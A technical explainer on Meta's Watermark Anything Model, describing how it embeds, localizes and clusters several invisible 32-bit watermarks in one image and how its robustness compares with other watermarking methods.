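# Meta's Watermark Anything Model: hiding and locating several invisible watermarks in one image

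## Why one watermark decision per image is not enough

The Watermark Anything Model (WAM) is a pair of neural networks that hide invisible marks in images, then find and read them. Meta's research laboratory FAIR published it in November 2024 with researchers at the French institutions École polytechnique and Inria. Most image watermark detectors decide whether a whole picture is marked. WAM decides this for every pixel, and it can read a different message from each marked part of a composite picture. *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as learning "what part comes from where".

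An invisible watermark is a change to pixel values that people do not notice but software can detect. Meta's *Video invisible watermarking at scale* (2025) lists some of the company's uses for these watermarks on its own platforms: detecting AI-generated videos, establishing who posted a video first, and identifying the camera or tool used to make it. Metadata, the older way to record such facts, is a set of labels stored in the file alongside the picture. Editing or re-encoding the file can remove those labels, whereas a watermark is part of the pixels and stays with them.

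WAM is a post-hoc method, meaning it adds the mark to a finished image, however that image was made. Other methods add the mark while an AI model is generating the image. WAM's first network, the embedder, takes an image and a message (a string of bits) and returns a nearly identical image that carries the message. The second network, the extractor, looks for the mark in an image that may have been shared or edited many times, without access to the original.

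### Faintness, robustness and length

A useful watermark has to be faint, survive editing and carry enough bits to be worth reading, but these requirements conflict.

Engineers usually measure faintness by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

Here MSE is the mean squared difference between the original and marked pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 255. A higher PSNR means a fainter mark. At 38 dB, roughly the level at which Sander and colleagues compared WAM with earlier methods, the typical change is about three steps out of 255. Such metrics are only a rough guide to what people see. When Meta first put invisible marks on video at scale, its engineers noticed visible artifacts even though two standard quality metrics gave high scores, and they had to tune the system by having people look at the results.

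A watermark is robust if its message remains readable after compression, cropping, resizing, filtering and other changes common online. A designer can make it more robust by strengthening the mark, which risks visible artifacts, or by repeating the message over many pixels, which leaves less room for a long message. The shortest possible mark, called "zero-bit", can only be present or absent, while a 32-bit message, the length WAM uses, can distinguish about 4.3 billion senders or images. Every added bit must share the same small amount of invisible change, and the survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) lists worse image quality, more misread bits and less resistance to attack as possible consequences.

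*WARP* (2026), a benchmark of 32 watermarking methods, found that older systems visibly degraded the picture as the message grew, while recent ones such as PixelSeal and InvisMark carry longer messages at equal or better image quality. Robustness increasingly limits these newer systems. WAM's designers had already accepted a short message so that it could survive heavy cropping.

### A marked figure in an unmarked photograph

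Suppose an AI image tool watermarks everything it makes. Someone uses it to generate a figure of a person, cuts the figure out and pastes it into an ordinary photograph, where it covers 10% of the picture. This kind of pasting is called splicing.

Detection means deciding whether the picture contains a mark, and here the right answer is yes. Researchers score it by the true positive rate, the share of marked images that the detector flags, and the false positive rate, the share of unmarked images that it flags by mistake. Decoding means reading the message, which in this case might be the tool's identification number. Researchers score it by bit accuracy, the share of bits read correctly. Random guessing averages 50%, so 60% is poor.

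Localization means finding the pixels that carry the mark, in this case those of the figure. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area. A detector that flagged the entire photograph would correctly detect the watermark but score only 0.10 on localization, because the figure fills 10% of the picture. One that flagged the figure plus a margin, 15% of the picture in total, would score 0.67.

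Earlier methods struggle with the pasted figure because they gather evidence from the whole picture. A simplified calculation gives a feel for the loss. Let each marked pixel carry a signal of strength $s$ under random noise of spread $\sigma$, and let the extractor average over all $N$ pixels. If the mark covers the whole picture, the ratio of signal to noise in that average is $s\sqrt{N}/\sigma$. If the mark covers only a fraction $p$, the average signal drops to $ps$ and the noise stays where it was, so the ratio becomes

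$$\frac{p\,s\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}.$$

For the pasted figure, that is a tenth of the original. An extractor that knew the outline could average over only the $pN$ marked pixels and would get $s\sqrt{pN}/\sigma$, about a third of the original. Knowing the outline therefore raises the ratio about threefold when the mark covers 10% of the picture, and tenfold when it covers 1%.

Neural extractors do more than take averages, but they have similar trouble with partly marked images. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask Image Watermarking*, give three causes. Training only on fully marked images doesn't prepare an extractor for partly marked ones. The unmarked pixels interfere with the reading. And since training rewards only whole-image reading, the embedder tends to spread the mark thinly, leaving a weak or fragmentary signal in any single patch.

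Sander and colleagues tested a case almost identical to the pasted figure. They marked 10,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, with five earlier methods, then pasted a tenth of each marked image onto a different background. The methods were DCT-DWT, a classical signal-processing method that the open image generator Stable Diffusion has used; HiDDeN, an early neural system; SSL and FNNS, which adjust the pixels step by step until a fixed network outputs the wanted message; and Adobe's TrustMark.

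| Method | Detected, whole image marked | Detected, 10% pasted elsewhere | Bit accuracy, 10% pasted elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCT-DWT | 77.1% | 0.5% | 62.8% |
| HiDDeN | 76.0% | 0.9% | 70.1% |
| SSL | 99.9% | 0.1% | 55.9% |
| FNNS | 99.6% | 41.1% | 88.7% |
| TrustMark | 99.8% | 1.3% | 55.7% |

Some of this collapse comes from the detection rule. Four of the methods have no detector of their own (TrustMark does), so the researchers reserved 16 bits as a fixed code and counted an image as marked if at most one of the 16 was wrong. Random bits pass that check with probability $17/2^{16}$, or about 0.026%, so false alarms are rare. But damaged messages often fail it too. A method that reads 88.7% of its bits correctly will pass only about 45% of the time, close to the 41.1% that FNNS managed. FNNS still recovered about 28 bits out of 32, which guessing would achieve roughly once in 100,000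 attempts, so a checker who already knew which message to expect could have recognized many of those images. SSL and TrustMark preserved too little of the message for this to help much. The test was also easier than a real forgery in one respect, because the pasted piece kept its original position, while a real forger would probably move and resize it.

Hu and colleagues, who have no tie to Meta but were promoting a rival system, found the same pattern on about 41,000 images. As the watermarked area shrank, the accuracy of six whole-image methods fell markedly, while the accuracy of WAM and the rival system, which later work calls MaskWM, stayed high.

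PixelSeal, a recent whole-image method with a 256-bit message, can read a message from a small region even though it was not built to. Yao, Poór and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Local Watermarks?*, confined the marks of several systems to one region of each image, covering between 9% and 15% of the picture on average. They scored each reading by how unlikely it was to arise from guessing, so a score of 3 means one chance in a thousand and a score of 6 means one in a million. On unedited images, PixelSeal averaged 6.73 and WAM averaged 3.39. PixelSeal's score still depended heavily on the size of the region. On edited COCO images, it was 0.36 for regions under 3% of the picture and 27.42 for regions between 40% and 85%. PixelSeal also returns no map, so someone who ran it on the photograph with the pasted figure might learn that the AI tool's mark was somewhere in the picture, but not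 that it was on the figure.

### How much marked area is enough?

If a system gives one answer per image, somebody has to decide how much of the picture must be marked for the answer to be yes. Sander and colleagues argue that flagging an image because of a small marked area may be unfair to an artist who used AI for a single detail, but ignoring small areas makes the mark easy to defeat, since anyone can paste marked material into a larger unmarked picture.

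Changing the threshold does not help much. Suppose a platform flags only images that are at least 20% marked. The photograph with the pasted figure passes as unmarked, and so does a wholly AI-made picture that someone has set inside a wide border. If the platform lowers the threshold to 5%, it catches both, but it also flags a painting in which the artist generated only one cloud. The size of the marked area is a poor guide to its importance, since ten percent of a news photograph may be a patch of sky or the face of the person in the story.

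The reverse case is at least as awkward. A camera might watermark every photograph it takes, and a forger might paste an unmarked figure into one of them. If 90 percent of the picture still carries the camera's mark, a single answer of "marked" would suggest that the whole image came from the camera. WAM's pixel-by-pixel map would show the figure's area as unmarked, though a person or a platform's policy would still have to decide what that means.

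### Forerunners

Researchers were working on detecting forged images long before AI-generated images existed. Around 2000, several groups developed semi-fragile watermarks to show where a picture had been tampered with. These watermarks survive mild processing such as compression but break wherever someone has altered the picture. Because they break easily, they are poorly suited to carrying a message about the image's origin.

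WAM and many other systems use the training method from HiDDeN, which Jiren Zhu and colleagues published in 2018. HiDDeN trains its embedder and extractor together and applies simulated edits to the image between them, so the embedder learns to write marks that the extractor can still read after editing. HiDDeN produces one message per image.

EditGuard, from 2024, combined the two approaches by hiding both a robust copyright message and a fragile template in the same picture. The template is a plain block of colour hidden across the image. To find edits, the software recovers the template, compares it with the original pixel by pixel, and reports a change where the two differ by more than a set amount. Hu and colleagues point out that two hidden signals can reduce image quality more than one, that each signal needs its own robustness, and that an intact patch of template does not guarantee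 that the copyright message is there too. In their tests, EditGuard read 99.9% of message bits from untouched images and about 55% after ordinary changes such as compression and blurring.

WAM's closest relative is AudioSeal, an earlier Meta system for audio whose developers included two of WAM's authors. AudioSeal detects watermarked speech moment by moment, so it can pick out a few seconds of cloned voice inside a genuine recording. WAM applies the same idea to the pixels of an image.

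*Where is the Watermark?* (2025), which describes localized image watermarking as little studied so far, objects that WAM's mark can persist through edits severe enough to degrade the picture. That may be undesirable for forensic work, so the paper proposes a mark designed to break under strong editing. A newspaper checking whether a photograph is as the camera took it would prefer a mark that breaks this way, while the maker of an AI tool wants its mark to survive heavy edits.

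### Authors, releases and licences

Tom Sander, Pierre Fernandez, Alain Durmus, Teddy Furon and Matthijs Douze wrote the WAM paper and released it with the code on 11 November 2024. It appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference.

The model has two sets of trained weights, the learned numbers that the code needs to work. Meta trained the first set on 118,000 COCO photographs with blurred faces, and its licence permits only non-commercial use. On 12 December 2024 Meta (2024) announced that it was re-releasing the model "under a permissive license". Meta's *watermark-anything* page on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face gives that licence as MIT, which allows commercial use with very few conditions. Meta trained the MIT weights on images from SA-1B, a large collection it built for teaching software to outline objects.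 *WAM MIT ONNX*, an outside developer's conversion of the model to another file format, leaves out the COCO weights because of their licence.

All the results in the paper come from the COCO weights. A company that builds a product on WAM has to use the SA-1B weights, so the published results are for a differently trained model.

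## How WAM writes, finds and reads its marks

WAM's embedder has 1.1 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while its extractor has 96 million. Sander and colleagues kept the embedder small so it could run quickly on the user's side. They found that the extractor had to be larger, probably because it must outline marked areas and read several messages, while the embedder writes only one message at a time.

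### Writing the whole message everywhere

Suppose the AI image tool marks its picture of a person before anyone cuts the figure out. The embedder first shrinks the picture to 256 × 256 pixels and compresses it to a grid of 32 × 32 cells. Each cell holds four numbers that summarize a block of 8 × 8 pixels.

The message takes a separate route. The embedder has a table of learned vectors, each a list of 32 numbers. For every position in the message, the table holds one vector for a 0 and another for a 1. The embedder looks up the vector $T(k, m_k)$ for each bit $m_k$ and averages all 32:

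$$v(m) = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{k=1}^{32} T(k, m_k)$$

Averaging can preserve the message. Changing bit $k$ from 0 to 1 always shifts the average by the same small vector. If the 32 possible shifts point in independent directions, every message has its own average. Vectors of 32 numbers can have up to 32 independent directions, which is just enough.

The embedder then copies $v(m)$ into all 1,024 cells, so that each cell holds both a summary of its own part of the picture and the entire message. *HiDDeN* (Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) copied its message across the image in the same way, so that each filter in the next layer would have the complete message at every position. If a network wrote the first bit in the top left corner and the last in the bottom right, every crop would remove part of the message. HiDDeN's reader averages over all positions before working out the bits, so it gives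 only one message per image, whereas WAM's extractor keeps the positions separate.

The second half of the embedder expands the grid into a signal $\delta$ with values between −1 and 1 for each pixel and colour. The network produces only this signal and not a new picture, so the fine detail of the original never has to pass through the coarse grid. WAM scales the signal and adds it to the original image $x$:

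$$x_m = x + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{JND}(x) \odot \delta(x, m)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the overall strength, normally 2, and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. $\mathrm{JND}(x)$ is a map that weakens the signal where people would notice it.

WAM uses the same small network for a photograph of 4,000 × 3,000 pixels. It shrinks the photograph to 256 × 256, computes the signal, enlarges the signal to 4,000 × 3,000 and adds it to the full-size photograph. Each value of the signal spreads over about 180 pixels.

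This saves a lot of computation, but *Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) lists several drawbacks. Stretching can spread the signal past the edge of an object onto a smooth background, where it is more visible. Patterns that go unnoticed in a small image can stand out in a large one. The mark in a large photograph also differs from those the extractor was trained on, because it has been stretched and shrunk. The paper's own system, PixelSeal, includes this resizing in its training. When it was trained at a fixed 256 × 256 instead, its bit accuracy after combined cropping, compression and darkening was 68% rather than 94%.

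### Where the eye tolerates change

The just-noticeable difference (JND) map estimates how far each pixel can change before a person sees it. WAM calculates the map with formulas that are based on a 1995 model of human vision and stay fixed during training.

One formula concerns brightness. Let $B$ be the average brightness of the pixels around a point, from 0 for black to 255 for white. The tolerated change is

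$$LA = \begin{cases} 17\left(1-\sqrt{B/127}\right)+3 & \text{if } B \le 127 \\[4pt] \dfrac{3}{128}(B-127)+3 & \text{if } B > 127 \end{cases}$$

This gives 20 steps in black areas, 3 in mid-grey and 6 in white. A second formula concerns contrast, since edges and textures hide small changes. If $C$ measures how sharply brightness changes at the point, then

$$CM = \frac{16\,C^{2.4}}{C^2+26^2}$$

which is zero on a flat surface and grows with the texture. The map adds the two values and subtracts a fraction of the smaller one. It also doubles the result for blue, to which the eye is less sensitive than to red or green.

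The mark is therefore concentrated along edges and in textures, and faint on a smooth grey sky. Sander and colleagues could still see it in some very white or very dark areas and in animal fur, where it formed repeating patterns. They suspect this happens because the map accounts for the photograph but not for the mark's own pattern. The brightness formula may also contribute, since it allows the largest changes in black areas.

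PixelSeal also uses a JND map. Souček and colleagues measured its effect with a predicted visibility score, on which 1 means that three quarters of observers would notice the difference. PixelSeal scored 0.44 with the map and 1.34 without it.

### Thirty-three numbers for every pixel

The extractor also works at 256 × 256. It divides the image into 256 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and passes them through a vision transformer, a network that can combine information from any of the patches. A second stage expands the result to full size and produces 33 numbers between 0 and 1 for each pixel. One number, $y_i^{\text{det}}$, is an estimate of whether pixel $i$ carries a watermark. The other 32, $y_{i,k}^{\text{dec}}$, are estimates of whether each bit $k$ of the message is a 1. The layout resembles that of Segment Anything, Meta's model for outlining objects, whose name WAM echoes.

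The numbers at each pixel are an estimate of the message in the area around it, because a single pixel that has changed by three brightness steps cannot hold 32 bits. The estimates at neighbouring pixels therefore tend to be right or wrong together.

### Phase one: robust but visible

Training begins with a photograph and a random message. The embedder marks the whole photograph. The training software then keeps the mark inside a randomly chosen area $r$, called a mask, and restores the original pixels everywhere else:

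$$x_{\text{masked}} = r \odot x_m + (1-r)\odot x$$

Both versions show the same scene, so the extractor cannot find the border from a change of subject or lighting and must rely on the watermark alone.

The mask is equally likely to be brush strokes, rectangles, the outlines of objects or the full image. Half the time the software inverts it, swapping the marked and unmarked areas. About one training image in eight gets an inverted full-image mask, which removes the watermark entirely. These images matter for detection because they give the extractor examples of pictures with no watermark. Sander and colleagues describe WAM as the first system whose extractor trained on both marked and unmarked images.

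Next the software edits the mixed image much as people do online. It may crop the image to as little as a third of its width and height, resize it, rotate it by up to 10 degrees, flip it, change its perspective or colours, blur it or compress it as a JPEG. When an edit moves pixels, the software moves the mask with them, so the mask still gives the correct answer for every pixel.

This training never moves a marked object separately from its surroundings, as cutting it out and pasting it elsewhere would. When Sander and colleagues released the MIT-licensed weights, they said the new model is better at handling marked objects that move within an image.

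Training adjusts both networks to reduce a total error, or loss, with two parts. The detection loss compares the presence score at each of the $N = 65{,}536$ pixels with the true answer $y_i^\star$, which is 1 for a marked pixel and 0 for an unmarked one:

$$\ell_{\text{det}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i^\star \log y_i^{\text{det}} + (1-y_i^\star)\log(1-y_i^{\text{det}})\right]$$

For a marked pixel, a score of 0.9 costs 0.11, a score of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a score of 0.1 costs 2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive. The decoding loss applies the same penalty to each bit, but only at marked pixels:

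$$\ell_{\text{dec}} = -\frac{1}{32\sum_i y_i^\star}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i^\star \sum_{k=1}^{32}\left[m_k \log y_{i,k}^{\text{dec}} + (1-m_k)\log(1-y_{i,k}^{\text{dec}})\right]$$

Because this formula divides by the number of marked pixels, misreading a small patch raises the loss as much as misreading a fully marked image. A method that spread its message thinly over the whole picture would do badly on this loss. The total loss is $\ell_{\text{det}} + 10\,\ell_{\text{dec}}$.

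Neither part penalizes a visible mark, so phase one ends with a robust but visible watermark. Its PSNR is about 25 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of 14 out of 255 in pixel values.

This order avoids a conflict that makes watermarking networks hard to train. A network can make its mark least visible by adding none, so one trained to hide its signal from the start may never learn to write one. Souček and colleagues used the same order for PixelSeal. When they instead set the mark to its final, faint strength from the beginning, the system learned nothing and its bit accuracy stayed at 50%.

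### Phase two: fainter marks and separate messages

Phase two adds the JND map. Sander and colleagues found that this made detection and reading slightly worse at first, but further training made up the loss. The PSNR rises to about 38 dB, which corresponds to a typical change in pixel values of roughly three steps out of 255.

It also corrects a fault introduced in phase one. There, all the marked pixels in an image carry the same message, so the extractor does best by pooling evidence from every marked patch and giving one answer throughout. When an image contains several messages, pooling mixes them up. When Sander and colleagues tested the phase-one model on such images, it read the same wrong message at every marked pixel.

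In phase two, some training images carry two or three messages in separate areas. The detection loss counts all these areas as marked, while the decoding loss checks each area against its own message. Training reduces the pooling of evidence across areas because it causes errors. The finished model could read five messages, each covering a tenth of the picture, although no training image had more than three.

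The embedder never receives the mask. To put two messages into one image, a user runs the embedder twice over the whole image and combines the wanted areas from the two results. Hu and colleagues argue that cutting a local mark out of a whole-image mark loses some of the signal. One version of their MaskWM gives the mask to the embedder, which can then concentrate the message inside the chosen area. Yao and colleagues think this more direct use of masks may be one reason MaskWM locates marks better than WAM.

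Sander and colleagues report that both phases of WAM's training together take about half a week on eight V100 graphics processors. Hu and colleagues report nearly a week for WAM, and they trained MaskWM in about 20 hours on a single, newer processor. They also offer MaskWM with messages of up to 128 bits, while both teams report that WAM becomes difficult to train beyond 32 bits.

### From pixels to one answer

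To outline the marked area, WAM keeps the pixels whose presence score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The researchers normally choose $\tau$ by measuring how many unmarked pixels pass it by mistake, and they used 0.5 in their tests with several messages. The score for the whole image is the share of pixels that pass:

$$s_{\text{det}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{y_i^{\text{det}} > \tau\}$$

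The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. In the main comparison with other methods, WAM flagged an image if $s_{\text{det}}$ exceeded 0.07, or about 4,588 of the 65,536 pixels. A pasted figure that fills 10% of the picture covers about 6,554 pixels, so WAM would flag the image even if the extractor missed a quarter of the figure. It would not flag an image whose mark covers only 5% of the picture, even if the extractor outlined the mark perfectly. Sander and colleagues chose 0.07 so that false alarms would be about as rare as with the other methods, and a user can set a different value.

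These counts don't grow with the size of the photograph. In a 12-million-pixel picture, the figure covers 1.2 million pixels, but the extractor still processes about 6,554 of the figure's pixels after shrinking the image.

If the image carries a single message, WAM reads each bit by averaging its estimates over the pixels that passed:

$$\hat m_k = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\{y_i^{\text{det}}>\tau\}\; y_{i,k}^{\text{dec}}}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\{y_i^{\text{det}}>\tau\}} > 0.5, \quad\text{otherwise } 0$$

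This resembles a majority vote, but confident pixels count for more. If three pixels give 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 for a bit, the average is 0.57 and the answer is 1, even though two of the three values are closer to 0. Leaving out the unmarked pixels removes most of the noise that causes whole-image methods to fail on the pasted figure. Hu and colleagues object that a plain average becomes unreliable when the marked area is very small, especially after editing, because few pixels contribute.

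### Sorting several messages

The average also fails when a picture contains several messages. Suppose three AI tools each supplied an equal part of a collage. For each bit, the average takes the value that at least two of the messages share. If the messages are random, the result matches each tool's message in only about 24 of 32 bits, so it probably identifies none of the tools.

WAM therefore rounds the estimates at each marked pixel to a 32-bit message and groups the pixels with DBSCAN, a general clustering method from 1996. DBSCAN compares the messages and ignores where the pixels are, so two distant patches with the same message end up in one group. WAM sets the distance $\varepsilon$ to 1, so two pixels count as neighbours if their messages differ by at most one bit. It sets the minimum neighbourhood size to 1,000, so a pixel can start a cluster only if its neighbourhood contains at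 least 1,000 pixels, including itself.

The method takes a pixel and counts its neighbours. If there are at least 1,000, it starts a cluster and adds them. It repeats the count for each new member, adding the neighbours of any that also have at least 1,000, until the cluster stops growing. It then does the same with the remaining pixels and labels any that fit in no cluster as noise. The number of clusters is the number of messages found, so nobody has to supply it in advance. WAM takes one of the decoded messages in each cluster as the message for that cluster.

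According to the manual page for scikit-learn's *sklearn.cluster.DBSCAN*, the implementation that WAM uses, $\varepsilon$ does not limit the width of a cluster. Two members can differ in several bits if a chain of neighbours connects them. Random messages are still very unlikely to merge, because they differ in 16 bits on average, and the chance that two differ in one bit or none is about 1 in 130 million. Consecutive serial numbers would be a poor choice because 1000 and 1001, for example, differ in a single bit, so DBSCAN would put both customers' areas into one cluster. A service could avoid this by assigning its messages at random.

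A photograph might contain two pasted figures from different tools, each filling 10% of the picture, and a marked logo of 900 pixels. If every pixel is read correctly, DBSCAN finds two clusters of about 6,554 pixels each and treats the logo as noise, although the logo still appears on the map of marked pixels. If the logo were the only marked object and covered 1,500 pixels, DBSCAN could recover its message, but the image score would be 2.3%, below the 7% threshold. The sample code that Sander and colleagues published with the model lowers DBSCAN's minimum to 500 pixels, which would be enough to read the 900-pixel logo.

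Grouping needs much more accurate readings than averaging does. Suppose every pixel in a 10% region has a 1% chance of misreading each bit, independently of the others. About 96% of the pixels then come within one bit of the true message. At a 5% error rate 52% do, and at 10% only 16% do, or about 1,025 pixels, which is barely enough for a cluster. At 12% no cluster forms, although averaging the same pixels would still give the right message. Real errors come in patches, so the limit will be less sharp. But the calculation fits what Sander and colleagues observed with five messages in one image. WAM could still separate the messages after a flip and a contrast change, but failed when JPEG compression followed.

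## How well the marks survive editing

The test with pasted pieces was part of Sander and colleagues' main test, in which they also edited the 10,000 COCO photographs in many other ways. WAM wrongly flagged 0.04% of unmarked photographs. Each cell in the table gives the share of marked images that the system detected, followed by its bit accuracy.

| Edit | WAM | FNNS | TrustMark |
|---|---|---|---|
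| None | 100% / 100% | 99.6% / 99.9% | 99.8% / 99.9% |
| Geometric (crop, rotation, flip, perspective) | 99.3% / 91.8% | 62.4% / 86.6% | 36.3% / 71.4% |
| Colour, blur and JPEG | 100% / 99.9% | 82.1% / 93.9% | 90.1% / 98.2% |
| Inpainting (about 30% of the picture replaced) | 97.9% / 99.2% | 89.4% / 97.3% | 39.4% / 83.2% |
| Splicing (10% of the picture marked) | 100% / 95.3% | 38.7% / 88.5% | about 1.7%, printed as 83.2% / 57.1% |

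TrustMark's printed splicing rate of 83.2% looks like a copying error. The same number appears in the neighbouring cell as TrustMark's bit accuracy after inpainting. The paper's appendix lists splicing rates of 2.0% for marked pieces set into the original photograph and 1.3% for pieces pasted onto another background. For every other method, the printed rate is the average of those two results, which would be about 1.7% for TrustMark.

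WAM detected the most images after every type of edit, but it did not always read the most bits. After a 10-degree rotation, it detected 97.7% of images and read 77.0% of their bits, while FNNS detected 76.0% and read 94.9%. FNNS also read more bits after cropping. FNNS's average is low partly because it could not read mirrored images, which WAM read without difficulty.

CIN, an earlier system with a 30-bit message, could also read small pasted pieces. It read 96.5% of bits correctly in the splicing test, slightly more than WAM, but its accuracy was no better than chance after geometric edits. The splicing test kept each piece in its original position, so CIN would probably have failed if the researchers had moved the pieces.

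On 100 high-resolution photographs, WAM did slightly worse after geometric edits, detecting watermarks in 96.1% of images and reading 89.0% of bits. Its results on spliced images barely changed.

### From bits to messages

A single wrong bit changes a message. If errors were independent, a bit accuracy of 95% would give a chance of $0.95^{32}$, or about 19%, of reading all 32 bits correctly. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance would be about 97%. Real errors tend to cluster in the most heavily damaged images, so the share of messages that survive intact is probably higher. Sander and colleagues report average bit accuracies, but not the share of messages that WAM read perfectly.

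A service can tolerate some errors if it keeps a list of the messages it has issued and matches each reading to the closest one. If each bit has an independent 95% chance of being read correctly, about 93% of readings would have at most three wrong bits. If the service has issued 1,000 random messages, an unrelated 32-bit string has about a 0.13% chance of coming that close to one of them. If it has issued a million, an unrelated string will on average be that close to more than one, so a match is weak evidence that the service issued the message. A damaged message is therefore better for identifying one of a thousand AI tools than one of a million users.

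Sander and colleagues argue that 32 bits are enough for most applications, because WAM detects marks separately and doesn't have to reserve any bits for detection. They suggest that a future version could carry more bits if it only had to handle marked areas covering at least 20% of the picture, or if it were trained on larger images.

### Small areas and several messages

To test WAM's maps, the researchers marked a rectangle in the centre of each image. When the rectangle covered 10% of the picture, WAM read about 31 of the 32 bits correctly. They then cropped the picture to its top left quarter, which left a marked area equal to 2.5% of the original, and enlarged the crop. WAM read about 25 bits correctly. Random guessing would do at least that well about once in a thousand attempts.

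WAM outlined the rectangles more accurately than EditGuard did, but when the mark covered 95% of the picture, its extractor tended to label the whole picture as marked. If a forger pastes a small unmarked figure into a photograph watermarked by a camera, most of the picture is still marked, so WAM could miss the forgery.

In the test with five messages per image, WAM's clustering step found an average of 4.95 in unedited images, with a bit accuracy of 98%. After a horizontal flip and an increase in contrast, the mean IoU was 85% and the bit accuracy still exceeded 95%. Adding JPEG compression cut the mean IoU to 59%, although the same compression hardly affects a single message that fills the image. The bit accuracies cover only the messages that the clustering step found, so missed messages do not lower them.

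### Stronger and overlapping marks

A user can change the strength of WAM's mark without retraining the model. Sander and colleagues measured the effect on images that they had compressed, brightened and cropped:

| Strength | PSNR | Bit accuracy after the three edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 44.1 dB | 71.0% |
| 1.5 | 40.7 dB | 84.3% |
| 2.0 (standard) | 38.3 dB | 88.8% |
| 2.5 | 36.4 dB | 90.8% |
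| 3.0 | 34.8 dB | 91.9% |

Raising the watermark strength from 1 to 2 adds about 18 percentage points of accuracy. Raising it from 2 to 3 adds only 3 more points and lowers image quality by 3.5 dB.

WAM's mark comes close to being noticeable on the visibility scale that Souček and colleagues used. On 1,000 AI-generated images, WAM scored 0.95, PixelSeal 0.34 and the least visible version of TrustMark 0.19.

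In another test, Sander and colleagues took 100 pictures and put two marks with different messages over the whole of each one. WAM detected a watermark in every picture, but the researchers didn't report whether it could read either message. If two AI tools marked the same picture one after the other, a platform could tell that the picture was marked but might not learn which tools had been used.

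### Comparison with marks made during generation

Stable Signature and Tree-Ring add their marks while an AI model is generating the image. Stable Signature adjusts the last stage of the generator so that its output always carries the mark. Tree-Ring adds circular patterns to the random noise the generator starts from. Sander and colleagues compared both with WAM on 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked images. When they allowed a false alarm rate of 1%, WAM detected every marked image after every type of edit. For spliced images, Stable Signature detected 90% and Tree-Ring none.

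At a stricter limit of 0.01% false alarms, WAM's detection rate for spliced images fell from 100% to zero, while Stable Signature still detected 81%. WAM's other results stayed at 100%. The drop probably comes from WAM's image score, which is only about 0.10 when the mark covers 10% of the picture. With 1,000 unmarked images, a 0.01% limit allows no false alarms, so a single unmarked image that scored higher than the spliced ones would put them all below the threshold. This sample is too small to measure such a rare error rate, but the result suggests that WAM cannot detect small marked areas under very strict limits on false alarms.

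The two methods that mark images during generation also have advantages. Stable Signature builds the marking into the model, so a company can release the generator openly. Tree-Ring causes almost no loss of image quality.

### Regeneration by AI models

An AI model can regenerate an entire picture so that it looks much the same but has different pixel values. WAM's message survived mild regeneration. In the strongest test, its bit accuracy fell to 49.1%, no better than guessing, and none of the seven other methods exceeded 65%. With a different type of model, WAM's accuracy fell to 53.7%, while TrustMark and MBRS, another earlier system, stayed near 98%. Sander and colleagues consider regeneration a weakness that WAM shares with other methods and that typical users are unlikely to exploit.

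But ordinary AI editing can have a similar effect. Yao and colleagues used an image generator to replace a randomly placed rectangle in each picture. The generator also altered pixels outside the rectangle, and on average none of the five systems tested could then read its message convincingly. For WAM and MaskWM, the loss was just as severe when the rectangle barely overlapped the marked area. Restoring the original pixels outside the rectangle made the average readings of WAM, MaskWM and PixelSeal statistically significant again. WAM's 97.9% detection rate after inpainting came from a test with a tool that changed only the selected area, so it doesn't apply to editors that re-render the whole picture.

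### Meta's own retest

In December 2025, Souček and colleagues retested WAM alongside PixelSeal. WAM's two lead authors, Sander and Fernandez, were on the team, so its weaker results are unlikely to be due to unfamiliarity with the model. The table shows results for 1,000 AI-generated images of 1280 × 1280 pixels. The evidence score is $-\log_{10}p$, where $p$ is the probability that guessing would get at least as many bits right.

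| Edit | WAM: bit accuracy | WAM: evidence | PixelSeal: bit accuracy | PixelSeal: evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (no edit) | 100% | 9.6 | 100% | 75.8 |
| Valuemetric (such as brightness) | 89% | 7.5 | 97% | 68.1 |
| Compression | 100% | 9.5 | 98% | 68.9 |
| Geometric | 77% | 4.7 | 95% | 63.9 |
| Combined | 62% | 1.6 | 91% | 50.3 |

In the new test, the combined edit halved the brightness, cropped the picture to half its area and applied strong JPEG compression. WAM scored 72% on real photographs. In WAM's own paper, it read 87.2% of bits after a combined edit that brightened the picture instead and compressed it less.

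WAM's evidence score cannot exceed 9.6, however well it reads. For a message of $n$ bits with $d$ errors,

$$p = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n}{k}.$$

A perfect reading has $d=0$, so $p=2^{-32}$, or about $10^{-9.6}$. With PixelSeal's 256 bits, $p$ can be as low as about $10^{-77}$. The difference matters when a platform searches a very large collection for one particular message. With 32 bits, a search of a billion unmarked images would produce on average about 0.2 perfect matches by chance, or about 1,300 matches if the platform accepted up to three wrong bits.

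These numbers assume that unmarked images produce random bits. Sander and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the bits are not random, so real error rates could differ. WAM also has a separate score for the presence of a mark, which the formula leaves out. The formula gives an error rate directly, but a user has to calibrate the score on unmarked images.

### The closest rival

Hu and colleagues compared WAM with their own MaskWM using 32-bit messages, at PSNRs of 39.3 dB for WAM and 39.5 dB for MaskWM. After colour changes, noise and compression, WAM read 99.9% of bits and MaskWM read 100%. After rotations, perspective changes and flips, WAM read 89.8% and MaskWM practically 100%.

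Part of that gap may come from differences in training. The test rotated images by up to 30 degrees. MaskWM was trained on rotations of up to 90 degrees, but WAM only on rotations of up to 10 degrees.

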